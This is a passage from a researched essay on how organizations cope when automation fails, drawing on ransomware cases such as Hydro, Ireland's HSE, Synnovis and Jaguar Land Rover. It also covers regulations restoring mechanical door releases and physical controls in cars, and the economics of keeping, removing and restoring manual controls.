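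Some machines also turned out to be hard to run by hand. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's article, Hydro's head of communication, Halvor Molland, concedes that the company had sometimes taken automation too far: "A few too many buttons are removed." No current employee had ever operated certain machines manually, so retired employees came back and offered to help. Hydro concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

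This is direct evidence that removing controls can leave a company without either the means or the skill to work by hand. But it is unclear how much the retirees achieved. Norwegian headlines claimed that pensioners had saved Hydro, which Molland thinks goes too far. BloombergQuint describes pensioners at one Norwegian plant helping to print and sort orders rather than operating machines.

### Ireland's hospitals go back to paper

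The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, discovered a ransomware attack early on May 14, 2021, and switched off all its computer systems to contain it. Staff across some 4,000 sites lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. They had no plan for losing all these systems at once. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that emergency planning had covered events such as storms and pandemics and assumed that the computers would keep working.

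Manual output varied widely between departments. Two days after the attack, the HSE's chief clinical officer warned family doctors that laboratories might be operating at as little as 10 percent of normal capacity (Mulholland, 2021, *Cyber attack slows down investigations into Covid-19 positive cases*). The figure was a warning rather than a measurement, but laboratory staff were typing in each patient's details and printing results on paper.

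All radiotherapy stopped at the five public centers. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) explains that software has to send each patient's treatment plan to the machine that delivers the radiation, so staff could not treat people by hand. The attack interrupted the treatment of 513 patients, and at first the centers could not identify them. Staff appealed through the national media for patients to phone in, asked them how many sessions they had already had, and searched confidential waste bins for paperwork.

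All five centers were treating patients again by May 30 and were at half capacity in early June. They recovered mostly because their software was restored, though private hospitals unaffected by the attack also helped. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Irish hospitals had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationwide.

PwC likewise observed that, across the health service, the departments arguably best able to carry on were those that still kept paper records. PwC took this as a sign of how much the HSE needed to modernize, which is reasonable, since paper is slower and harder to share in normal use. But modernization will remove the fallback that worked best in 2021, and the HSE will have no replacement unless it deliberately provides one.

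*A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 36 health workers, found that the attack had a "negligible" effect on services that used paper. Staff in some residential homes had more time to talk to residents. Elsewhere, many employees had never kept records on paper and had to learn from more experienced colleagues. Clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose radiotherapy treatments from memory, and months later one clinician was still waking at four in the morning, worrying about those decisions.

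The attackers released the decryption key on May 20, although the HSE had refused to pay the ransom. PwC thinks recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key. Even with it, the HSE needed until September 21, 130 days after the attack, to decrypt all its servers.

*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the HSE's spending on the attack in 2021 at €51 million. This figure excludes independently run hospitals and the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. In one group of hospitals, five teams were still doing this in July, according to the Oireachtas (2021), Ireland's parliament. That group alone had cancelled about 10,000 appointments and procedures. Some records were permanently lost. The auditor could not determine the long-term effect on patients, partly because COVID-19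 was also causing cancellations.

### Blood tests in London

Synnovis runs laboratories that test blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. A ransomware attack on June 3, 2024, affected all its IT systems. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* quotes a message in which Synnovis told family doctors it could process at most 400 of their samples a day, compared with about 10,000 normally. This 4 percent figure understates what the laboratories could do, because Synnovis was saving its capacity for urgent work.

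About a month after the attack, pathology services were at 54 percent of their earlier capacity, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024). By the end of July they had reached 67 percent. These figures don't measure manual work alone, because Synnovis was rebuilding more than 60 core laboratory systems that summer and output rose as they came back. Other laboratories also took over many non-urgent tests.

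Hospitals also worked around the missing results by using type O blood, which doctors can give to patients whose blood type they do not know. But this used up a scarce supply, and the National Health Service (NHS) had to appeal for donors. The workaround would have become harder to sustain the longer it went on.

The two most affected hospital trusts (the public bodies that run NHS hospitals) postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Synnovis later put its own costs at about £33 million.

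Estimates of patient harm changed over time. HSJ's *Huge cyber attack caused minimal patient harm, ICB claims* reported an early NHS claim of five cases of "moderate" harm and nothing worse. King's College Hospital later investigated a patient's unexpected death during the attack. The hospital found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, according to a statement republished by Patient Safety Learning, but could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome. Early counts of harm are probably too low, because a late result may harm a patient without anyone connecting the two.

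### Jaguar Land Rover sends its workers home

Attackers targeted Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors, on August 31, 2025, and the company halted all production at its British factories for five weeks from the next day, The Independent reported. JLR told factory staff to stay at home. Its British dealers could not register new cars or supply parts, according to teiss' *Cyberattack Drains £196m From JLR’s Quarterly Results*.

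JLR probably lacked information rather than labor, since people do much of the work of assembling a car. A factory that builds cars to order has to bring the right seat, wiring and trim to each car in the right sequence, and schedule and pay the suppliers who make them. Hydro's workers could make something useful by working from one sheet of paper, but a car needs thousands of parts. JLR also chose to stop production while it dealt with the attack, so its zero output doesn't show how much its workers could have produced.

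Production was back to normal by mid-November. JLR supplied about 125,000 vehicles to dealers in the second half of 2025, some 66,000 fewer than a year earlier. The attack explains only part of the drop, because JLR was also phasing out its old Jaguar models (JLR, 2026), and US tariffs and a weak Chinese market hurt sales. In the last quarter, deliveries to dealers fell by 43 percent but dealers' sales to customers fell by only 25 percent, presumably because dealers could sell cars they already had.

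JLR (2025) reported that the attack cost it £196 million in the quarter to September. DIGIT notes that this excludes lost sales. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the damage to the UK at £1.9 billion and counted about 5,000 affected businesses, according to Newswav's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack cost company nearly £200m*. Many of those businesses had working computers and available staff, but no customer able to take their parts.

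### What made manual work possible

Machines that could run without the central network helped most. Hydro's power stations escaped the attack because Norwegian rules required the company to keep the stations' systems separate from its main network. In Ireland, small stand-alone radiotherapy units kept working while the larger networked machines beside them could not be used.

Working machines aren't enough if staff don't know what to make or where to send it. Asahi, the Japanese drinks company, restarted its breweries within days of a ransomware attack in September 2025, but its ordering and shipping systems stayed down for about two months. Employees took orders by phone and fax, and soft-drink sales that October were about 40 percent lower than a year before.

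Recent paper records can solve this problem at almost no cost. The sales manager at Hydro's plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders every Monday. The plant ran more or less normally after the attack, while colleagues elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for customers' details. Weekly printouts work well for a factory whose orders change from week to week, but they would be much less useful in a hospital, where a patient's condition can change in an hour. Some Irish departments had backups with basic patient data from the previous week or two, and these soon went out of date.

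Complicated scheduling was harder to do by hand. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines had aircraft and pilots ready to fly, but its software for matching crews to flights could not catch up with the disruption, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Restoring automation can also take a lot of manual work. Technicians had to go to many of the crashed computers and repair them one at a time.

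Manual work needs spare people as well. Hydro's salespeople could act as messengers because the attack left them with nothing else to do, and Irish radiotherapy staff ran telephone lines while their machines were off. When an attack in September 2025 disabled check-in software made by Collins Aerospace, airline staff at several European airports wrote out boarding passes and luggage labels by hand. At Brussels they could not keep up, and the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Check-in staff have few idle colleagues to help them when every passenger takes several times as long.

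Shops had an easier time, since customers could still carry goods to a till. Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, kept its stores open after a cyberattack in spring 2025 and tracked food deliveries by hand, which left some shelves empty and increased food waste. It stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected the attack to reduce its profits by around £300 million before insurance. Like Kroger, it fell back on an older system that was still in everyday use, in this case its stores.

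### Work that can wait, for a while

Organizations also coped by postponing work, which makes a fallback look better in its first weeks than it would later. An Irish laboratory specialist told the Medical Independent (2021) that the line between urgent and routine care was already blurring within a week of the attack, and that routine care would soon become more urgent.

Suppose a laboratory normally does 1,000 tests a day, of which 200 are urgent, and can do 300 by hand. At first, it does every urgent test and postpones 700 others each day. If each postponed test becomes urgent after four weeks, the laboratory faces 900 urgent tests a day from the fifth week, three times what it can do. The fallback was adequate at first but is now dangerous, even though the staff work as fast as before.

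Outside help was similarly limited because it depended on computers elsewhere still working. Irish hospitals sent patients to private clinics, Synnovis sent samples to other laboratories, and Hydro's plant in Magnor, Norway, recovered its production software from a copy that a sister plant in Denmark sent on a flash drive. If the same fault had disabled every hospital or laboratory at once, each would have had only its own staff and paper to rely on.

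### Weeks and years

Published cases probably give too favorable a picture of manual fallback. Hydro's case is well known partly because the company recovered and was willing to talk about it, and its executives had reason to praise their employees. A company that fails is less likely to commission a review of what its staff did by hand. KNP, a British trucking group, collapsed in 2023, a few months after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs. The Irish case is less prone to this bias because a public body has to account for itself whether or not it did well, though PwC still relied largely on documents and interviews from the HSE.

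These cases are also biased in the other direction, because a cyberattack comes without warning and cuts off access to records. An organization that chose to give up an automated system could first print or copy its data and hire and train people, so it might do much better than Hydro or the HSE did in their first week. The attacks are therefore better evidence of what happens when automation fails suddenly than of what a planned return to manual work would achieve.

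The harder problem is that nearly all of these fallbacks ended when the software came back. Staff worked long hours because they expected the crisis to pass. They used up stocks, borrowed other people's capacity and left records to type in later. Hydro's managers could ask for weekend work for two months, but running that way for five years would have required hiring more people and either raising prices or accepting lower profits. In Ireland, staff dropped many of their workarounds as soon as their systems returned, which suggests that they did not find working that way tolerable.

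Of these cases, South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust, comes closest to a lasting fallback. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025) reports that all services were restored in December 2024. However, The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026) found that the trust still could not order blood tests or receive the results electronically. Laboratories phoned through critical results and sent the rest on paper or as files, which staff uploaded to patients' records by hand.

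By early January 2026, the trust estimated that 161,560 reports had reached patients' records late, or about 280 a day since the attack. It had recorded 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or delayed results. The trust acknowledged that its manual process could cause copying errors and mistaken identities.

So a manual fallback can last for more than 18 months, at least when it replaces one link between systems that otherwise work. The staff still fell behind, even though the laboratories were analyzing the samples by machine and a mental health trust probably needs fewer urgent blood results than a general hospital. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, is now studying how well hospitals prepare for losing their electronic records. Its report is expected in spring 2027, according to HSSIB's *Electronic patient record systems*.

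Organizations can also lose the skills needed for manual fallback before anything fails. Hydro could call on people who remembered working the machines by hand and had retired recently enough to come back. If the machines stay automated for another 20 years, few of those people will be available, and Hydro would have to train others on whatever manual controls it had kept or restored.

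## Controls restored by regulation: door releases and buttons in cars

Hydro chose to restore some manual controls after a cyberattack exposed their absence. Governments have begun to demand similar changes from carmakers, many of which have replaced mechanical door handles with electric ones and dashboard buttons with touchscreens. The US Navy has also ordered manual controls restored on its destroyers. In all these cases people were still using the machines every day, so they are favorable cases for testing whether removed controls can be restored.

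### How an electric door traps people

In a traditional car door, a cable or rod connects the handle to the latch. In an electric one, the handle or button sends a signal, and a small motor releases the latch. The motor runs on the car's 12-volt battery, not the large one that drives the wheels. If the small battery goes flat, or a crash cuts its wiring, the motor cannot release the latch. Some outside handles also lie flush with the door until a motor pushes them out, so a rescuer may have nothing to grip.

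Carmakers usually add a mechanical release inside the car as a backup. NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) describes the 2022 Tesla Model 3, in which each front door has an unlabeled lever in front of the window switches and the rear doors have no mechanical release. The owner's manual explains the lever but warns against using it while the car has power, unless necessary. An owner who follows this advice gets no practice using the lever, and a passenger who has never seen the manual may not know it exists.

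Kevin Clouse, who owned one of these cars, could not find the lever after a head-on collision in which the car lost power and caught fire. He had to climb into the back and leave through a rear window (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*). The front seats had a working lever but lacked the information needed to use it.

People outside the car may have no manual control either. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025), into about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021. Nine owners had reported that they could not open the doors, typically when a parent was outside and a child was in the back seat. Four of them broke a window, and none reported seeing a low-battery warning beforehand. Tesla's manual explains how to restore power from outside by connecting another 12-volt source to two points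 on the car, but a parent in a parking lot is unlikely to have one. A small child may be unable to work the release inside.

Fortune (2025) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 15 deaths over a decade in a dozen incidents involving Tesla doors that occupants or rescuers could not open. The count does not show how many of these people would have lived if the doors had opened, since some may already have been fatally injured. It could also be too low, because a burned car with no survivors may leave little evidence of who tried which handle.

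### The American investigations

Clouse asked NHTSA to open a defect investigation into the hidden lever, and the agency refused in July 2026. It had found only one complaint about the problem in that model, his own. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence that the lever is easy to find, because most owners never need it and people who die in a fire can't file a complaint.

NHTSA's other, stronger reason was that the federal standard on door locks and latches does not specify where an emergency release must be or whether it needs a label. The standard exists mainly to keep doors shut in a crash, so that people aren't thrown out. As with the brake pedal, the old rules were written for a familiar piece of equipment, but this time they left a gap that let carmakers hide it.

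The agency did grant a separate petition for a new rule requiring "a robust and obvious door egress system" in all motor vehicles, which commits it only to considering a rule. The petitioner wanted the rule to cover cars sold from 2030. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer for a road-safety group, told Kovac that this date was unlikely and other vehicle-safety rules had taken up to 15 years. In May, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches. Neither chamber had passed it by late July.

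The Model Y investigation was still open that month, according to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026). Tesla had said in September 2025 it was redesigning its handles so that one motion would work both the electronic and mechanical releases. That would probably be better than a label, because people would practice the emergency movement every time they got out.

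### China's rule on door handles

China moved faster, announcing a mandatory national standard in February 2026 that requires a mechanical handle on both the outside and the inside of every car door except the tailgate (Li, 2026, *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*). The government can refuse to approve a model that does not meet the standard.

The outside handle must open the door without tools after an airbag has gone off or the battery has begun to overheat, even if the car has locked itself. The handle must also have room for a hand at all times. Günnel, in *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*, gives the minimum space as 2.4 by 0.8 by 1.0 inches, which rules out a handle that stays flush until a motor pushes it out.

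The drafting group's December 2025 explanatory note sets out the requirements for interior door handles. Each door must have at least one mechanical handle in plain view from the seat and no more than 30 centimeters from the door's edge. Unless it is a conventional handle that moves in only one direction, it needs a permanent symbol visible in the dark, and words or pictures explaining how to use it.

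The same group looked at 63 models from 20 companies and tested three cars in detail. With the power off, people could open all three from the inside by hand. However, one car had no room for a hand behind its retracted outside handle, another lacked the required markings inside, and the third required people to use both mechanical handles on a door to open it. Three cars are a small sample, but the result fits the American cases, in which the lever worked but people didn't know where it was.

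Newly approved models must meet most of the standard from January 1, 2027, and the hand-space requirement from January 1, 2028. Models that already have approval have until January 1, 2029 to comply. Tesla introduced its pop-out handles with the Model S in 2012, so flush handles will have been on sale for about 17 years by the 2029 deadline.

The standard does not apply to cars already on the road. Regulators dealt with those through a recall in August 2026, in which nine carmakers agreed to fix about 4.3 million vehicles (The Straits Times, *China flexes its car-safety chops with huge recall of Tesla, other cars*, 2026). Nearly 2.98 million were Teslas. For most of the cars, the remedy is a warning label beside the inside release (Popa, *China is recalling millions of EVs because the emergency release blends into the trim*, 2026). *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall*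 (Huang, 2026) lists two other remedies, more visible covers for the release and software that lowers the windows after an accident.

The labels are cheap and address the main problem for people inside. The window software is less reassuring because it needs electricity and so presumably has to act before the 12-volt supply fails. None of these remedies gives rescuers a mechanical handle on the outside, and many of the cars will probably keep their electric handles for as long as they are in use.

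Hong Kong has asked for even less. Since October 2025, its Transport Department has required anyone privately importing a car with electronic handles to submit instructions for the manual release at the inspection before the car's first registration. The rule better informs owners but does not require any change to the door.

### Physical throttles on American destroyers

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew controlled the ship's rudder and engines through touchscreens. The captain had noticed the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well.

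The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering, although steering was available from the neighboring console. The crew then tried to slow down. The on-screen throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, so only the left shaft slowed at first, which helped swing the ship left into the tanker's path. The collision happened about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. A sailor with a hand on two physical levers can feel that one is further forward than the other. Levers might therefore have prevented the uneven slowing, but the crew could still have transferred the steering by mistake.

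In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would start putting physical throttles back on its destroyers within about two years. It had surveyed crews after the collision, and throttles were their most common request. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programs, said the new equipment would come as a kit that was fairly easy to install. The Navy could do this without a new law because it owned the ships and employed the crews who had asked for the change.

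### Buttons in cars

The Swedish car magazine *Vi Bilägare* compared touchscreens and buttons in 2022. Its drivers had time to learn each car's controls, then drove 12 cars at 110 kilometers per hour on an airfield and performed the same four sets of tasks in each, including turning on the seat heating, tuning the radio and resetting the trip computer. The tasks took 10 seconds in a 2005 Volvo with buttons, which traveled 306 meters in that time, and 23.5 seconds in a Tesla Model 3. They took longest in an MG, which traveled 1,372 meters in 44.9 seconds.

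The comparison is less controlled than a laboratory experiment because the cars differed in much more than their buttons. The test took only 13.7 seconds in a modern Volvo with a touchscreen, so a well-arranged screen can come close to buttons. The magazine measured only time, not crashes, but a driver who spends an extra half minute on a screen has less attention for the road.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, added physical controls to its criteria in January 2026. A car earns points if its turn signals, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call have physical controls. The criteria also cover how electric door handles work after a crash. A carmaker can legally sell a car that doesn't meet the criteria, but the car would lose points and might lose a star that the carmaker wanted to advertise.

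In August 2026, China was seeking public comment on a draft standard that would require dedicated physical controls for functions such as turn signals, wipers and gear shifting in all newly made vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026). AutoBuzz's *China says enough with touchscreens, mandates physical buttons from 2027* adds that each control would need an operating area of at least 10 by 10 millimeters, and that the rule would prohibit Tesla's practice of having drivers change gear mainly on the touchscreen.

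| Measure | Status | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| China: mechanical door handles | Law | 2027 to 2029, in stages |
| China: physical buttons | Draft law in August 2026 | Planned for July 2027 |
| Euro NCAP: physical buttons | Voluntary rating | January 2026 |
| United States: obvious door releases | NHTSA considering a rule | No date |

### What made reversal possible

The people who needed these controls were still there to ask for them: drivers complained and sued, and sailors answered a survey. The missing part was also small, so a carmaker could add a handle without redesigning the motor or the roof, and suppliers had never stopped making mechanical handles for other cars. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), several new Chinese models had already gone back to traditional or partly recessed handles by July 2026.

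Deaths drew attention to the problem, but they don't fully explain the timing of China's rule. In October 2025 the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 died in a fire after passers-by failed to open the doors. This crash may have added urgency, but it did not prompt the rule, because the drafting group had started work in 2024 and Chinese officials had published the draft standard for comment in September 2025.

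China's market power then gave the rule influence abroad. Bill Russo, a consultant in Shanghai, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that he expected Tesla to design for the Chinese requirement everywhere because it sells and builds so many cars there. But a large market alone doesn't produce such a rule. The United States also has a large market, the same cheap part and a longer public record of deaths, and it still has no rule. The Navy didn't need market power because it was both owner and employer.

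### A vehicle that nobody drives

A robotaxi still carries passengers, so the argument for a mechanical door release applies to it as fully as to other cars. The argument may even be stronger, since most riders have never sat in that car before. But riders have no use for a steering wheel or turn-signal buttons in normal service, and the vehicle's buyer is often a fleet company that would rather not pay for a steering wheel.

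Firefighters are the people most likely to ask for driving controls, as the Austin fire chief has, but they don't buy the cars. The harm they worry about is also harder to see than a person trapped in a burning vehicle. If a patient dies because a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death certificate will probably list a heart attack, and investigators would have to work out whether the delay contributed to the death.

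Restoring driving controls may not be cheap either. The Cybercab's touchscreen joystick suggests that a basic control can be, but a conventional steering wheel needs a column, cabin space and a driver's seat. NHTSA has the legal power to require a steering wheel, but it is removing rules written for cars that have one. A driverless delivery van with no seats would not even have passengers, the people who have done most to bring door handles back.

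## What keeping, removing and restoring controls costs

A fleet company that buys vehicles without steering wheels may be making a sensible decision for itself, because it avoids paying for wheels it will probably never need. If it does need one, adding it to a finished vehicle will cost far more than including it at the factory. Economists' studies of similar problems in printing works, railways and factories help explain why an owner who regrets automating may still be right to carry on, and why a choice that suits the owner can be bad for everybody else.

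### Money already spent

A sunk cost is spending that owners can't recover, whatever they decide next, so it shouldn't influence a rational owner's decision. If a company spent 10 million on a robotic warehouse last year and can't get the money back, that spending isn't a reason to keep the robots.

Sunk costs still matter indirectly, because the spending usually leaves behind equipment that is cheap to run. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. Operating it costs $1,500, and the other $4,000 repays the purchase. Once the press is installed, its owner would rather run it for anything above $1,500 than leave it idle. If the owner could move it and earn a net $1,000 elsewhere, the minimum rises to $2,500. Buying a new press would be worthwhile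 only if it earned the full $5,500.

Suppose an automated warehouse has the same costs as the press, and a warehouse run by people could do the same work for $4,000 a day, including the cost of the building. A company starting from nothing would save $1,500 a day by choosing people. But if a company already owns the robots, keeping them costs at most $2,500 a day, so it would lose at least $1,500 a day by switching to people, even though buying the robots was a mistake.

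In *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on how past choices shape economies, Puffert calls this effect trivial because it lasts only until the equipment wears out. The effect also protects old controls, since a driving desk already on a train costs only its upkeep. Owners are therefore most likely to remove controls when they replace equipment, which is also the cheapest time to put controls back. Taxi fleets replace equipment every few years, but metros do so perhaps once in several decades.

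### Equipment with only one use

An owner has more reason to keep equipment that nobody else wants. Asset specificity is how much value an asset loses when it is used for something other than what it was built for. An ordinary van has little, because thousands of businesses could use it. A robot that runs only on one company's storage grid has a great deal, as Kroger's write-down of its robotic warehouses suggests. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), applies the idea to people and places too. A technician who has spent ten years learning one supplier's grid has skills worth less anywhere else.

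Specificity also lets a machine's supplier take advantage of its user. In the printing example, the publisher might come to depend on the press, and the press owner could then demand more than $5,500 by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait a few weeks for another printer, generally don't. A company whose warehouse can't run without one supplier's software is in a position like the newspaper's. If it can still work by hand, it can refuse an unreasonable price increase, so the backup may be worth something even if the software never fails. Klein and colleagues treat such standby facilities as a waste that mistrust makes necessary, which is fair if a reliable contract could provide the same protection for less.

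Williamson notes that designers can make an asset less specific by giving up some performance. A warehouse with aisles stores fewer goods, but people, forklift trucks and another company's robots can all use it.

### Waiting to see

Uncertainty makes owners slower both to start a project and to abandon it. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated when a firm should enter or leave a business if the price of its product moves unpredictably. Suppose the firm's running costs are 100 a year, entering costs 200, leaving costs 100, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the firm expected the price to stay where it was, it would enter at 110 (the running costs plus interest on the entry cost) and leave at 95 (the running costs minus interest on the exit cost). If the price is unpredictable, the firm should enter only at some price above 110 and leave only at some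 price below 95. Between those two prices, firms should neither enter nor leave. Dixit found that the gap was significant even with small sunk costs.

Owners wait because they might learn something that saves them the cost of switching back to manual work. Suppose a factory has ten years of use left, automation costs 15 a year more than manual work, and switching back costs 100. If the extra cost is certain to stay at 15, the owner should switch now, spending 100 to save 150.

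Now suppose the supplier has an even chance of fixing the automation within a year. After that, the automation will cost no more than manual work if the repair succeeds, and an extra 30 a year if it fails. The extra cost still averages 15 a year, so switching now still gains 50 on average. But an owner who waits needs to switch only if the repair fails, spending 100 to save 270 over the remaining nine years. Waiting gains 170 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 85. So the owner should keep the bad automation for another year, and may then face a similar choice.

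More uncertainty doesn't always produce more delay. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* found that the gap between entry and exit tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. When shocks last longer, established firms become more likely to leave.

The same reasoning should make owners slow to remove controls. A company that doesn't know how well its automation will work can learn more by running it for a few years with the controls still in place. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, similarly finds that uncertainty can favor either waiting or paying for a limited trial before committing. Being able to return to manual operation can even speed up automation. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Dixit, Robert Pindyck and two other economists show that a firm is more willing to invest if it can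 pull out later. A hospital that can return to paper might reasonably try new software sooner than one that can't.

### When others have to change too

An owner who wants to restore manual work may find that everyone else has adapted to automation. Many technologies have increasing returns: they become more valuable as more people use them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive before anyone has decided which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it. A small payment to individual drivers wouldn't reverse the choice, because nobody wants to be the only person driving on the other side.

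The result can be worse for everyone than the alternative. In an example of Arthur's that Puffert reproduces, one technique is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. A second technique starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares the current values and picks the first technique. After 90 adoptions it is worth 19, but the second would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

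Manual operation costs less per user when more people rely on it. Human drivers benefit from driving schools, mechanics who know steering columns, and factories that make the parts, and these all need customers. If most fleets stopped using drivers, the fleets that kept them might pay more for these services, much as the cost per cash payment rises when few people use cash.

Britain's small coal wagons show how long such a problem can last. Railways and collieries kept using them until the middle of the 20th century. Puffert cites one historian's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had gone. Larger wagons arrived only after the government nationalized both industries. Another historian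 thinks the small wagons were efficient because they suited small deliveries, so the size of the loss is disputed.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people stay stuck with a worse technology when a better one is worth the cost of switching. In Arthur's example, a company that owned the second technique could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. If nobody can profit from the change, they argue, keeping the existing technology is efficient. This is a good argument against restoring every control that people miss, but it applies only to the choice that remains after a control is gone. A steering wheel that costs 1,000 to include and 20,000 to restore may not be worth restoring, even if removing it was a mistake.

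*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a trap involving staff rather than equipment. The firms in the paper all use generative AI, either alongside a full team of specialists or in place of much of the team. A full team costs more in wages but lets the firm keep more of each dollar of sales, so it is profitable only in a busy market. Staff also spend their wages locally, which helps make the market busy.

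Suppose a team adds 30 to a firm's wage bill and lets the firm keep another 10 percent of its sales. If every firm has a team and sales are 350 each, a team brings in 35, which is more than its wages. If every firm automates and sales fall to 250 each, a team would bring in only 25. No firm would gain by rebuilding its team alone, although all of them would earn more if they did so together. The model doesn't show how often this happens, and the problem would matter less for firms whose customers live elsewhere.

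### A worked example

An owner and the public can reach different decisions about the same control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Keeping a driving control in a vehicle for five years costs 1,000, including upkeep. Each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that the automation will fail in a way that leaves the vehicle useless without a human driver, or about 2.5 percent over the five years. If this happens and the vehicle has no control, the owner has to spend 20,000 to fit one and loses 200 a day during the 90-day wait for the work.

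The failure would therefore cost the owner 38,000. At a probability of 2.5 percent, the expected loss is 950. Keeping the control costs 1,000, so a rational owner leaves it out.

But suppose each idle vehicle also does 300 a day of harm to other people, such as patients who can't get to a clinic. The owner doesn't pay for this harm, but it adds 27,000 to the total loss and raises the expected loss to 1,625, so keeping the control would be better for society.

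The sums also change if every fleet fails at once, because all the owners would need the same workshops and parts. For that case, the table uses an assumed refit time of one year.

| Situation | Refit | Lost income | Harm to others | Total | Expected loss at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, owner's costs | 20,000 | 18,000 | Not counted | 38,000 | 950 |
| One vehicle, everyone's costs | 20,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 65,000 | 1,625 |
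| All fleets, owner's costs | 20,000 | 73,000 | Not counted | 93,000 | 2,325 |
| All fleets, everyone's costs | 20,000 | 73,000 | 109,500 | 202,500 | 5,063 |

An owner who foresaw the year-long wait would keep the control out of self-interest alone. But the wait depends on other owners. If they have all kept their controls, the workshops are free and a refit takes 90 days, so leaving the control out is cheaper for the owner. The owner breaks even at a wait of 100 days, when the total loss is 40,000 and the expected loss is 1,000. Owners would therefore tend to drop controls until they expected to wait about 100 days. If harm to other people is counted, a control is worth keeping whenever the wait would be longer than 40 days.

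A small change in the risk would also reverse the owner's decision. If the annual chance were 0.6 percent instead of 0.5, the expected loss would be about 1,140 and the owner would keep the control. Nobody can measure the chance of such a rare failure that precisely, so two sensible owners with the same vehicles could easily disagree.

The calculation leaves out interest, which would make a failure far in the future count for slightly less. It allows only one failure per vehicle, which is reasonable because the vehicle has a control after the refit. It also assumes that a control works whenever someone needs it and that someone knows how to use it.

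### Restarting the F-22

The example's fixed price for a refit is probably its most optimistic assumption. The supplier of the old part may have closed or moved on to other work. If the drawings are lost, engineers may have to work out the design again by measuring a surviving part. Other parts of the machine may also have changed to suit the missing control. The designer of a car without a steering wheel can turn the seats to face each other and move the airbags, and anyone who later adds a wheel has to undo those changes too. If the extra work doubled the price of a refit to 40,000, the owner's expected loss would rise to 1,450.

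Restoring a capability can cost far more than keeping it, as estimates for the US Air Force's F-22 fighter show. The case involves restarting a production line rather than restoring a control, but its cost estimates are unusually detailed. The Air Force had originally wanted 381 of the aircraft, and production ended at 187. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* found that keeping all the government's special tools, rather than only those needed for maintenance, would add a one-time cost of $17 million and a very small amount each year. RAND had also estimated that closing the line and restarting it later would cost $225 million to $720 million, according to Defense Daily's *RAND: Restarting F-22 Production After A Stop Likely Would Cost $450 Million*.

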